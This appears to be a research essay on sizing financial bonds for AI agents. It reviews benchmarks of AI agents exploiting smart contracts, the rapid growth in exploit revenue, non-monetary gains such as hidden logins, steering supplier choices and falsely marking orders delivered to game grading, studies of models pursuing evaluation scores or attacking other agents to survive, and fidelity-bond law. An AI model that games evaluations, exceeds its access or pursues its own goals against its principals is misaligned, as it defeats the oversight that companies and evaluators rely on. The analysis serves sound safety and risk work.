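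Ruan and Zhang warn that large bonds may also concentrate the work among operators with plenty of capital. They calculate that tying up $376,000 for one day costs about $103 at 10% a year, far more than the $0.10 to $1 they estimate for running the AI model on a task. Joint liability is easier to enforce against a few large operators than against hundreds of small ones, but each large operator is also closer to controlling 2,000 votes by itself.

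## AI agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities for profit

A designer can calculate how much money 2,000 votes or five bridge signatures will release, because the rules are public. Software also contains undiscovered flaws, and the profit from exploiting them depends on how skilled the attacker is at finding them.

Suppose the purchasing agent's company uses payment software with an undiscovered flaw that lets anyone with a purchasing login draw on other departments' accounts, which hold $2 million. An agent that doesn't notice the flaw can take only the $50,000 in its own account, while a more skilled agent with the same login and bond can find the flaw and take $2.05 million, 41 times as much.

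Let A be the set of all actions that the agent's access makes possible, and F the part of A that the agent can find and carry out. The agent's maximum profit is

max of G(*a*) over all *a* in F ≤ max of G(*a*) over all *a* in A.

Extractable value is defined over all of A, but a test of one agent covers only F. The test therefore gives a lower bound, which can go out of date as soon as the operator switches to a better model.

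Researchers can measure this effect in money using smart contracts. They can copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day, let an AI agent attack the copy, and add up the value of what the agent takes.

### Simulated thefts from real contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test of this kind, SCONE-bench, with the AI company Anthropic in December 2025. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, leaving out thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing keys. Each agent had an hour per attempt and started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, so it didn't need a flash loan. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

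The models might have read about some of these thefts during training. On 34 contracts that thieves exploited after the training data ended, three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) succeeded in 19 cases and took up to $4.6 million. The best result a year earlier was about $5,000. Over that year, the amount the leading models could take doubled roughly every 1.3 months.

Two models can exploit the same flaw and make very different amounts of money. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 looked for everything else the flaw exposed. A test that recorded only success or failure would have rated them equal. A bond based on GPT-5's result would have covered less than a third of what Opus 4.5 took.

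These figures are revenue and don't subtract the cost of finding a contract with a flaw. To estimate that cost, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, which would have left a thief with $218.

If checking a contract costs *c* and a share *p* of contracts have a flaw that the agent can exploit, searching is profitable when the average haul is more than *c*/*p*. For GPT-5 that was

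$1.22 / (2/2,849) ≈ $1,738.

Better models lower this threshold by finding more flaws or using less computation. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text processed per successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of the scan fell by a similar proportion, the threshold would drop to about $520, and many smaller contracts would be worth attacking.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the test in May with 12 thefts reported since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and found that revenue had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. They estimated the earlier doubling time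 at 1.1 months, slightly shorter than the original study's 1.3 months. The $35 million and the $4.6 million come from different contracts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the models improved.

### Why other tests give different answers

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 541 past thefts and had agents attempt 200 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in total. On average it made 44% of what the original thief had made, counting anything above the thief's profit as 100%. The researchers helped the agents by telling them what type of flaw each contract had and which function contained it.

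The models' memory of published thefts explains only part of this success. Opus 4.7 averaged 45% on thefts before 2025 and 39% on later ones. Huang and colleagues say the later thefts happened after the models' training data ended. A model's price was also a poor guide to how much it could steal. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, took $44.7 million at 37 cents per case, while Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million at $4.45 per case.

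In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, which tests agents on flaws from past code-review contests. The best agent found 45.6% of 120 flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model in the study. The best agent identified the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 flaws, with six hours per case, none of the 110 attempts made money.

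Peng and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. The timing explains at most part of the difference in results, because older models had already exploited more than half of the recent SCONE-bench contracts. The test conditions also differed. Their agents had no hints and had to obtain the tokens they needed for an attack, whereas SCONE-bench supplied the contract's code, plenty of money and eight attempts.

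The maximum profit could be above zero despite the 110 failures, because a dishonest operator can supply whatever the test withheld. In one EVMbench experiment, hints raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. In Peng and colleagues' comparisons, changing the software that connects a model to its tools altered the share of flaws the model found by up to five percentage points. A test meant to inform a bond should therefore give the agent generous help, good tools and many attempts.

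### Real thefts that may have involved AI

AI's contribution to actual thefts is harder to establish. The DeFi project Truebit lost about $26 million in early 2026 through a contract more than five years old. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reports that a security executive thought AI had probably assisted the attacker, but nobody had confirmed this. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm quoted in BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, found that the attacker's address had taken 5 ETH from a smaller project 12 days earlier. It concluded that the attacker was searching contracts methodically and moving on to bigger targets.

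An AI could have carried out a methodical search, but so could a person with ordinary scanning software. Cheng and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that an AI worked alone. Of the models they tested, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could exploit the Truebit contract, and both came out after the theft. The attacker might still have used an older model to narrow the search.

AI's role in the largest theft of the year, about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, is similarly uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts suspect the hackers used AI to research targets and trick employees, but that this is unconfirmed. Investigators believe the hackers got in through a software engineer's laptop. According to an expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance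 hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the hackers also turned one of Binance's internal AI tools against it. That tool was useful to the thieves because of its access to Binance's systems, regardless of its skill at hacking.

The evidence of AI use is stronger in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found the attackers had used open-source AI agents. But this case provides little evidence about profit.

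SCONE-bench's contract tests exclude deception and stolen keys, so they leave out thefts like the one at Binance. That theft was more than 11 times as large as the total that all ten models took from the benchmark's 405 contracts.

### What rapid growth would do to a bond

If the profit available to an agent doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

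| Time since the test | Doubling every 1.3 months | Doubling every 0.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 3 months | 5 times | 20 times |
| 6 months | 25 times | 380 times |
| 12 months | 600 times | 145,000 times |

Suppose a test shows that the purchasing agent could take $2,000 by exploiting flaws, so the company considers the operator's $10,000 bond more than enough. If that profit grows at the slower rate, it reaches $10,000 in three months and $49,000 in six. At the faster rate, it reaches $10,000 in seven weeks and about $760,000 in six months.

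Small differences in the estimated growth rate change the projection considerably. Using a doubling time of 1.1 months for the earlier period instead of 1.3 raises the six-month factor from 25 to 44. Neither rate can continue for long. At 0.7 months per doubling, Mythos Preview's $35 million would become $13 billion after six months and about $5 trillion after a year, while DL News values the whole DeFi industry at $130 billion.

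### Why the trend can't simply continue

Revenue grows in jumps because a few contracts hold most of the money. Suppose nine flawed contracts hold $50,000 each and a tenth holds $5 million. A model that can exploit only the nine small ones takes $450,000. If the next model can exploit all ten, revenue rises about twelvefold from one additional contract. An even more skilled model can't take any more from these contracts, because the previous one could already exploit them all.

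The money in the actual data is similarly concentrated in a few cases. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money in the SCONE-bench cases that postdated the models' training. In CyberChainBench's records, the median thief made $49,000, but the largest theft was $513 million, nearly half the total for all 541 cases. A model that averages a smaller share of the original thieves' profits can therefore take more money in total. GLM-5.1 averaged 25% and took $35.0 million, while GPT-5.4 averaged 43% and took $25.3 million.

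Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between a theft's complexity and its revenue, which depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. A designer therefore can't assume that the richest contracts are the hardest to exploit. The amount a contract holds also limits what each theft can take, and that limit changes over time. One of the new flaws in their scan was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to take.

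The 0.7-month doubling time may also depend heavily on a single model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend in developing exploits, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model had advanced much at discovering flaws. Companies using it reported many more flaws, but Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in credits to search. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better.

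Other measures of skill have grown more slowly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human. The length of task that AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If profit grew at that rate, the $10,000 bond in the example would last 13 months instead of seven weeks. But profit can grow faster than task length when a small gain in skill lets an agent exploit a contract that holds a lot of money. Huang and colleagues saw a related pattern within single attempts, where agents often made nothing for many steps and then took nearly everything in the next few.

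Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before thieves do. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Mythos Preview was announced. Earlier AI tools may already have removed many flaws from well-guarded software. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, the model found only one minor flaw.

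Better defense would slow the growth in profit, but attackers have advantages. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Fixing a vulnerability can also be harder than exploiting it. In CyberChainBench, no model repaired even a quarter of the contracts it tried without breaking their normal functions. Only 153 of the 541 contracts were designed to allow repairs.

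A public security fix can help attackers until users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which a model turned public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can also have little time to act once a flaw is found. Of the two flawed contracts in Xiao and colleagues' scan, an anonymous volunteer rescued the money from one, but a thief took about $1,000 from the other, four days after the AI had found its flaw.

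### How soon everyone has the same skill

Limiting access to a model such as Mythos Preview gives defenders time only until an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, catches up. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for recent models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

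eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports scores of 84.5% for the open-weight GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on a test of finding known flaws. The gap was wider on a test of building working exploits, the skill that matters most to a thief, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These tests count completed tasks, so they don't measure how much money either model could take.

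Cost is unlikely to deter attackers for long. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack on a computer network costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, but as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it, so a developer's restrictions on hacking are hard to enforce.

### Sizing a bond when skill is increasing

A company should base the bond on a test of the strongest model the operator could plausibly obtain, rather than the model the operator says it uses. A dishonest operator could secretly switch models or give the purchasing agent's login to a more skilled agent.

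The company also needs to decide how long a test result stays valid. If it requires a new test every *t* months and the last one showed a profit of P, the bond should exceed

min(P × 2^(*t*/*d*), V),

where V is the most the agent could take with perfect skill. Suppose P is $2,000, V is the $50,000 in the account, and profit doubles every 0.7 months. With monthly tests, the bond must exceed about $5,400. With quarterly tests, it must exceed $39,000. With a test every six months, the formula gives the full $50,000, so the test result no longer makes any difference.

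Testing isn't worthwhile for an account this small. If capital costs 10% a year, monthly testing would save less than $4,500 a year, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a single simulated attack with Mythos Preview could cost more than that. But if V were $50 million, bonding all of it would cost $5 million a year, so the company would have a strong reason to test often and accept a smaller bond.

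The smaller bond would be risky whatever margin the company added, because the next model may find a flaw worth a thousand times more. A bond of V is safer, but the company has to count everything that an undiscovered flaw could expose. In the faulty payment software example, that is $2.05 million rather than $50,000.

A fixed expiry date also works poorly when skill improves in jumps. In the May 2026 test, every model except Mythos Preview failed to exploit Makina, one of the 12 contracts, even with eight attempts each. A bond due for review in June would have been out of date in April, when Mythos Preview appeared. The contract with the operator could instead make the bond expire on a set date or when a stronger model is released, whichever comes first, and suspend the agent's access to large accounts until the company has retested the agent.

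## Gains that are not money

If an agent broke into the payment software only to read the company's contracts, a test that adds up stolen money would record no gain. Yet a competitor might value those contracts at far more than the $50,000 in the account. The table lists six gains that a money figure can leave out.

| Gain | What the purchasing agent might do | Could the operator sell it? |
|---|---|---|
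| Information | Copy suppliers' sealed bids | Yes, to a rival supplier |
| Lasting access | Create a second login that still works after its contract ends | Yes, to other thieves |
| Computing power | Run outside jobs on the company's cloud account | Yes, by the hour |
| Influence over a decision | Steer orders to a supplier it favors | Only if somebody would pay for that outcome |
| A better score in training or evaluation | Mark late orders as delivered because reviewers grade it on delivery | No |
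| Advantage for a rival firm or state | Delay parts for a product that a competitor is racing to match | Only to that rival or its allies |

Real models have shown signs of pursuing some of these gains. For instance, nearly all the agents that METR reviewed from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on influence in which researchers told models to send money through a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often the models tried again. The more a model said it liked a donation to a recipient, the more times it tended to retry. A purchasing agent that gave up sooner on suppliers it disliked would change where the company's money went without gaining any money itself.

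### The smallest payment that would replace the gain

The price of such a gain, *p*, is the smallest payment for which the party that wants it would give it up. That party is the agent if it has aims of its own, and otherwise whoever directs it. If G is the gain in money, the bond B must satisfy

B > G + *p*.

Suppose $15,000 is the least the operator would accept to give up the copied bids. The agent can also take the $50,000 in the account, so the bond must exceed $65,000.

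The designer has to price, as a single bundle, everything the agent could take. A password and the device that generates its login codes may be worthless separately but worth $100,000 together. Money the operator expects to make from the gain belongs in either G or *p*, but not both.

Two comparisons narrow the range of *p*. If somebody would buy the gain for *r*, the operator won't give it up for less. If the operator could buy an identical replacement for *c*, any payment above *c* leaves it better off. Therefore

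*r* ≤ *p* ≤ *c*.

Suppose the agent can use 1,000 of the company's processors for a 48-hour weekend. If renting a processor costs $2 an hour and the operator could resell the time for $1 an hour, *p* is between $48,000 and $96,000. A better score usually has no buyer and no substitute, so the designer has to infer its dollar value from what the agent says or does.

### Market prices

Stolen hacking tools can be sold, but the dollar figures attached to them vary widely. In February 2026 a US court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a defense contractor, to 87 months in prison for selling eight components of such tools to a Russian broker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* puts his employer's loss at $35 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia says in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense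 Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that Williams sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Nobody has published what they were worth to the broker's clients, who include the Russian government.

If an AI agent had the same access, the $4 million would suggest a floor for *p*. A state might gain more from the tools than the employer lost, so the employer's loss isn't a ceiling.

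Advertised prices are less reliable than completed sales. 9to5Mac reports that the broker Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for unknown flaws that let someone break into an iPhone. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) treats a broker's price list as an offer, not as evidence that anyone paid those prices. It treats a $20 million figure from Operation Zero the same way. Based on court documents, SecurityWeek identifies Operation Zero as the likely buyer of Williams's tools. An offer can overstate resale value, while the confirmed sales may leave out the most expensive ones because buyers and sellers keep them secret.

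Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a flaw is worth what a particular buyer expects to gain from lasting access, minus the costs of obtaining and keeping it, so it has no intrinsic price. Suppose the purchasing agent's hidden login lets its owner skim $500 a month, and the company has a 5% chance each month of finding it. The owner can expect to take about $500/0.05 = $10,000, or $50,000 if the chance is 1%. An owner who waits for an unusually large balance could take much more, and one who wants to spy may not care about the balance.

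Market prices also depend on how common something is. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* finds that Crowdfense pays much less for flaws in edge devices, such as the equipment that connects an office to the internet. These flaws may be cheaper only because they are easy to find, and access to an office network can still be extremely valuable to an intruder.

### Replacement cost

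Replacement cost gives the upper bound that market prices lack, but it can fall quickly. The security firm XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a working attack on the Chrome browser in six days. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) values the attack at $250,000. Another firm, Xint, tested publicly available models on a serious Chrome flaw that wasn't in their training data (*The falling cost of a hack*). The models couldn't find the flaw in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September.

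Cheaper replacements reduce what a thief could gain by stealing a hacking tool, but not the value of what the tool can unlock, which the designer has to count separately. The upper bound also fails when the substitute is not identical. Computing cannot reproduce a supplier's sealed bid before the deadline, and a buyer whom cloud companies refuse to serve may value stolen processors far above the normal rent.

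### Asking for a price

If the designer asks the operator what the bids are worth to it, the operator has a reason to name a low figure, because that would reduce its bond. Even an honest answer about what somebody would pay can understate *p*. A startup with $20,000 in the bank can't pay $100,000 for a rival's bids, but once it has them it might refuse $100,000 to give them up.

Answers from AI models depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for hotel features from the choices they made as travel assistants. Describing the customer as a business traveler or showing expensive past bookings raised these amounts, while describing the customer as a student or showing cheap past bookings lowered them.

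*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared how 24 models ranked values when asked about them in general with the rankings implied by their choices in specific situations. When the researchers allowed neutral answers to the general questions, the two rankings matched much better. When they also allowed neutral answers in the specific situations, many models kept choosing them, and the correlation between the rankings fell to around zero or below.

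### Experiments with trade-offs

Observing choices avoids some of these problems. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, had six models decide whether a user should accept an inconvenience for money. They tried 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and defined a model's price as the sum it accepted half the time. The table shows four models' prices for making the user wait an extra hour.

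| Model | Original question | Model reasons before answering | User asks in the first person | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | Under €0.10 | €1.19 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | Over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €1.51 | €4.41 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 | €2.49 | €4.76 |

The price Llama put on a user's time rose more than a thousandfold when the question was in Chinese. These models are now old, and they were valuing the user's time rather than a gain of their own.

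*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) studied stakes that would affect the model itself. The researchers adapted a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024). In the game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers tested each severity 50 times and looked for the level at which a model picked 3 half the time.

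The study tested eight models on six stakes each. Only five of the 48 combinations showed a clear and orderly trade-off, and 26 showed none. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at almost any risk of deletion but didn't react to losing computing power. Even an orderly trade-off is measured in game points, which can't be converted to dollars.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) used coins instead. In one version, letters on a model's favorite topic cost ten times as much to read as letters on its least favorite topic. Testing a single price ratio can show that a model values something above or below a certain level, but finding the price it would pay requires testing many ratios.

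Newer models give more consistent answers, at least about gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, to find the smallest sure payment each model would accept. A model that maximized its average payoff would accept about 10 tokens. Changes in wording and format moved the smallest accepted payment by less than 0.2 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by up to 1.5 tokens for Claude Opus 5.

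The same researchers then told nine models that the tokens would determine how much computing power an AI received, how strongly its responses would be steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a person received. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't react to any of the stakes. The researchers suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff. If so, their answers are weak evidence of how much they value computing power.

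Trials with small stakes can also be a poor guide to behavior when the stakes are large. Opus 5 accepted a sure payment about 5% below a gamble's average payout when that average was $10, and about 15% below when it was $10 million.

A price depends on how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that the strength of models' preferences was less stable than their order. Twelve models chose among investments with different risks and returns. Their rankings mostly stayed the same, but moving an option in the list or adding a clearly worse one could change how strongly they preferred one investment to another.

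Small changes in strength can produce large changes in price. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates exchange rates between goods by fitting a logarithmic curve to a model's choices. If *m* dollars are worth *a* × ln(*m*) + *b* to a model, a gain worth U has the price

*p* = e^((U − *b*)/*a*).

When *a* is 1, an error of one unit in U multiplies the price by 2.7, and an error of three units multiplies it by 20.

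Preferences measured in choices may not affect how well a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ranked outcomes by the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. They then promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%.

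*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) came closer to real stakes by making 20 models start the task they chose. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, including a dislike of tedious work, which makes measuring preferences more promising as models improve. However, the experiment ranked tasks against one another and didn't assign them monetary values.

A price measured on one model may not hold for the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances, and that Sonnet 5 was more willing to trade helpfulness for changes meant to improve its welfare. An operator can also deliberately change a model's preferences, as Buchanan and Foster did when they trained one to match a chosen attitude to risk. An experiment can therefore estimate *p* for one model at one time, but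 it can't supply an upper bound for the bond.

### When no sum is enough

Some gains may have no finite price. Suppose the value an AI places on having *m* dollars is

100 × *m*/(*m* + 1,000,000) points.

The value of the AI's money never reaches 100 points, however much it has. A goal worth 60 points has a price of $1.5 million, and one worth 99 points has a price of $99 million. If the goal is worth 100 points or more, no payment can replace it, so *p* is infinite and no bond satisfies B > G + *p*. Forfeiting a bond can't hurt the AI enough to outweigh such a goal either, because all the money it could ever own is worth less to it.

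A finite price can cause the same problem. If the AI has $10 million, losing it all means a loss of about 91 points, which it would accept for a goal worth 99 points. The rule requires a bond of more than $99 million, which the AI can't post.

A state may want something other than money. The state-linked hackers blamed for the KelpDAO theft took something with a market price, but a government that wanted to cripple an enemy's payment system during a war might refuse any sum to stop.

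Experiments can't easily identify a goal that a model wouldn't give up for any sum of money. In Cedro and colleagues' study, Mixtral refused €1,000 in exchange for a user enduring moderate pain, but that was the largest offer, and it might have accepted more. The method in *Utility Engineering* can't detect such a goal because it uses a logarithmic curve, which rises without limit, so some sum of money always matches the gain.

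The evidence that current models have overriding goals is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak support in both. One gave models little way to keep their goal except harmful action. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked with either prompt. The drop suggests that GPT-4o was responding to the wording, although an agent that wanted to survive might also attack less if it believed nothing was at stake.

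### Blocking the steps

Even a goal that can't be priced usually requires intermediate steps, and the system's designer may be able to block one of them. Suppose a foreign government secretly controls the operator of a company's purchasing agent and wants the design of a part the company buys. The agent has to open the design files and send them out. If the company gives the agent only part numbers and quantities, the agent can't deliver the design, however much the government wants it.

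This replaces the comparison of bond and gain with a different one. Let K be the cost of the cheapest route to the goal and R the most that the attacker can spend. The attack fails if

K > R,

whatever the goal is worth. Blocking a step helps only if every cheap route depends on it. If the agent can also read the design in a supplier's email, restricting the files achieves nothing. Cheaper hacking lowers K, and a government's R may be enormous.

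Making a step expensive deters helpers who don't share the goal. The Russian government may have wanted the American hacking tools for a purpose that money couldn't serve, but the broker still needed someone like Williams, who sold them for money. A buyer could have offered him more than $4 million, but had little reason to pay more than equivalent tools would cost elsewhere. A bond above that replacement cost would have made the sale unprofitable for Williams if he was certain to lose the bond.

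The same bond wouldn't deter an agent that had the overriding goal itself, because it values each step as much as the goal that the step makes possible. Influence over a decision is also hard to block, because it may not require any forbidden step. An agent that ranks suppliers can favor one in the ranking it was asked to produce. The company can have a person choose the supplier, but if that person always accepts the agent's ranking, the agent still controls the decision.

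## How employers size fidelity bonds and crime insurance to an employee's access

Employers had to estimate how much an insider could steal long before AI agents existed. A bookkeeper who can sign checks could empty the account, so the employer has to decide how much coverage to buy. US regulators have formulas for the amount, based on facts about the firm or the job, that don't require anyone to work out how the bookkeeper might steal.

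Employers usually protect themselves with a fidelity bond, which is a type of insurance despite its name. The employer pays a premium, and if an employee steals, the insurer repays the employer up to a limit. The University of North Florida's *Fidelity Bonds* explains that the insurer can then try to recover the money from the employee. Crime insurance is broader and often covers theft by outsiders too.

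Suppose a purchasing clerk steals $50,000 from an employer with a $60,000 fidelity bond. The insurer pays the employer $50,000, and the clerk keeps the stolen money unless somebody recovers it. If the clerk had posted $60,000 of their own money as a bond and forfeited it, the theft would have left them $10,000 worse off. A fidelity bond therefore mainly compensates the victim, unlike a bond posted by the worker, which mainly deters theft. The victim may even pay for the fidelity bond. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Protect Your Employee Benefit Plan With An ERISA Fidelity Bond* explains that a pension plan may buy one with its own assets because the bond protects the plan rather than the person handling its money.

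A clerk who thinks only about money will steal G dollars unless

G < *q* × (R + J + W),

where *q* is the chance of being caught, R is what the employer or insurer would recover, J is the cost to the clerk of fines and prison, and W is the future pay the clerk would lose. The size of the fidelity bond does not appear. It can matter indirectly, since employees who know they are bonded may expect the insurer to pursue them, as the University of North Florida points out. But raising the limit from $60,000 to $600,000 would do little to discourage a theft of $50,000.

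### What the legal formulas measure

ERISA, the US pension law, ties the size of the bond closely to a person's access. As of July 2026, *Amount of the Bond*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires anyone who handles a plan's money to have a bond of at least 10% of the amount they handled in the previous year. The minimum is $1,000 and the cap is normally $500,000 per plan.

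"Handled" means all the money the person could cause the plan to lose through fraud, alone or with others. Suppose a bank holds a plan's assets, and an executive can authorize only the payment of benefits and bills. If the bank's controls work, only the money paid out counts. If the executive could get control of the whole fund, all of it counts, even if little of it moves in a normal year. The whole fund also counts for an administrator who can dismiss the bank.

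Other regulators base the minimum bond on the size of the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) schedule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets minimum bonds for investment companies, such as mutual funds, according to their gross assets. FINRA's *4360. Fidelity Bonds* sets minimums for US brokers according to their net capital requirement, the cushion of liquid assets that a broker must keep.

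Some states use a formula called an exposure index to size insurance companies' fidelity bonds. The State of Indiana's *Suggested Minimum Amounts of Fidelity Insurance* adds 5% of the insurer's admitted assets (those regulators let it count) to 10% of its gross income. A table converts the index into a range for the bond. *Fidelity Bond*, in the Administrative Rules of Montana, used the same index in January 2025.

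| Rule | What the bond depends on | Lowest requirement | Highest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension law | Funds a person handled last year | $1,000 | $500,000 per plan, or $1 million if the plan holds the employer's securities |
| SEC schedule | Gross assets | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| FINRA rule | Required net capital | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Indiana's exposure index | Assets and income | $15,000 to $25,000 | $4.5 million to $5 million |

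These formulas can produce different bond amounts for the same firm. Suppose a firm has $60 million in assets, and its finance manager can pay out only $2 million a year because a bank controls the rest. The pension rule would require a $200,000 bond for the manager, while the SEC schedule would require a $400,000 bond for the firm because it also counts the assets the manager can't pay out.

If the bank's controls lapse and the manager can move all $60 million, the pension bond would be $6 million at 10%, but the cap limits it to $500,000. The SEC minimum stays at $400,000, but the SEC requires the fund's independent directors to consider how much money staff can reach and to approve a larger bond if that is reasonable. The investment company Rand Capital, which had between $50 million and $75 million in assets, chose $450,000 of cover when its minimum was $400,000.

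The SEC minimum falls from 10% of assets for a company with $500,000 to about 0.06% for one with $4.5 billion, where the required dollar amount reaches its maximum. A bond that small can be reasonable insurance if most thefts are small, but it isn't an upper bound on what an employee could take. Inflation has also weakened the pension rule by reducing the value of its fixed $500,000 cap. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluating the Department's Regulations and Guidance on ERISA Bonding Requirements* (2018) traces the rule to laws of 1959 and 1962 and describes the regulations as largely unchanged since the 1970s.

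The pension rules address one problem the purchasing agent's 20 clients had when they all relied on the same $60,000 bond. If an administrator handles $100,000 for one plan and $500,000 for another, a shared bond must be at least $60,000. If both plans suffer losses and the smaller one claims more than its $10,000 share, it must make the excess available to the larger one. The same approach would require a $100,000 bond for the 20 clients, who have $50,000 each, and would guarantee each client $5,000. But the operator could still steal $1 million, so dividing the bond fairly wouldn't deter the theft.

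### Evidence that losses grow with access

The largest body of data comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional organization for investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) found that the median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times the median for other employees. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* puts the median for owners and executives at $475,000. Frauds by three or more people caused a median loss almost six times that of frauds by one person.

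In earlier editions, long-serving employees also caused larger losses than recent hires. Long service can bring more access, but it also gives a thief more time. In the 2026 data, frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while those lasting more than five years had a median of $1.12 million, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

These comparisons fit the idea that greater access leads to greater losses, but they don't isolate the effect of access. An executive can usually reach more money than a clerk and can also overrule people who might object. Groups may cause larger losses because they combine their access, or because recruiting partners is only worthwhile when the potential gain is large.

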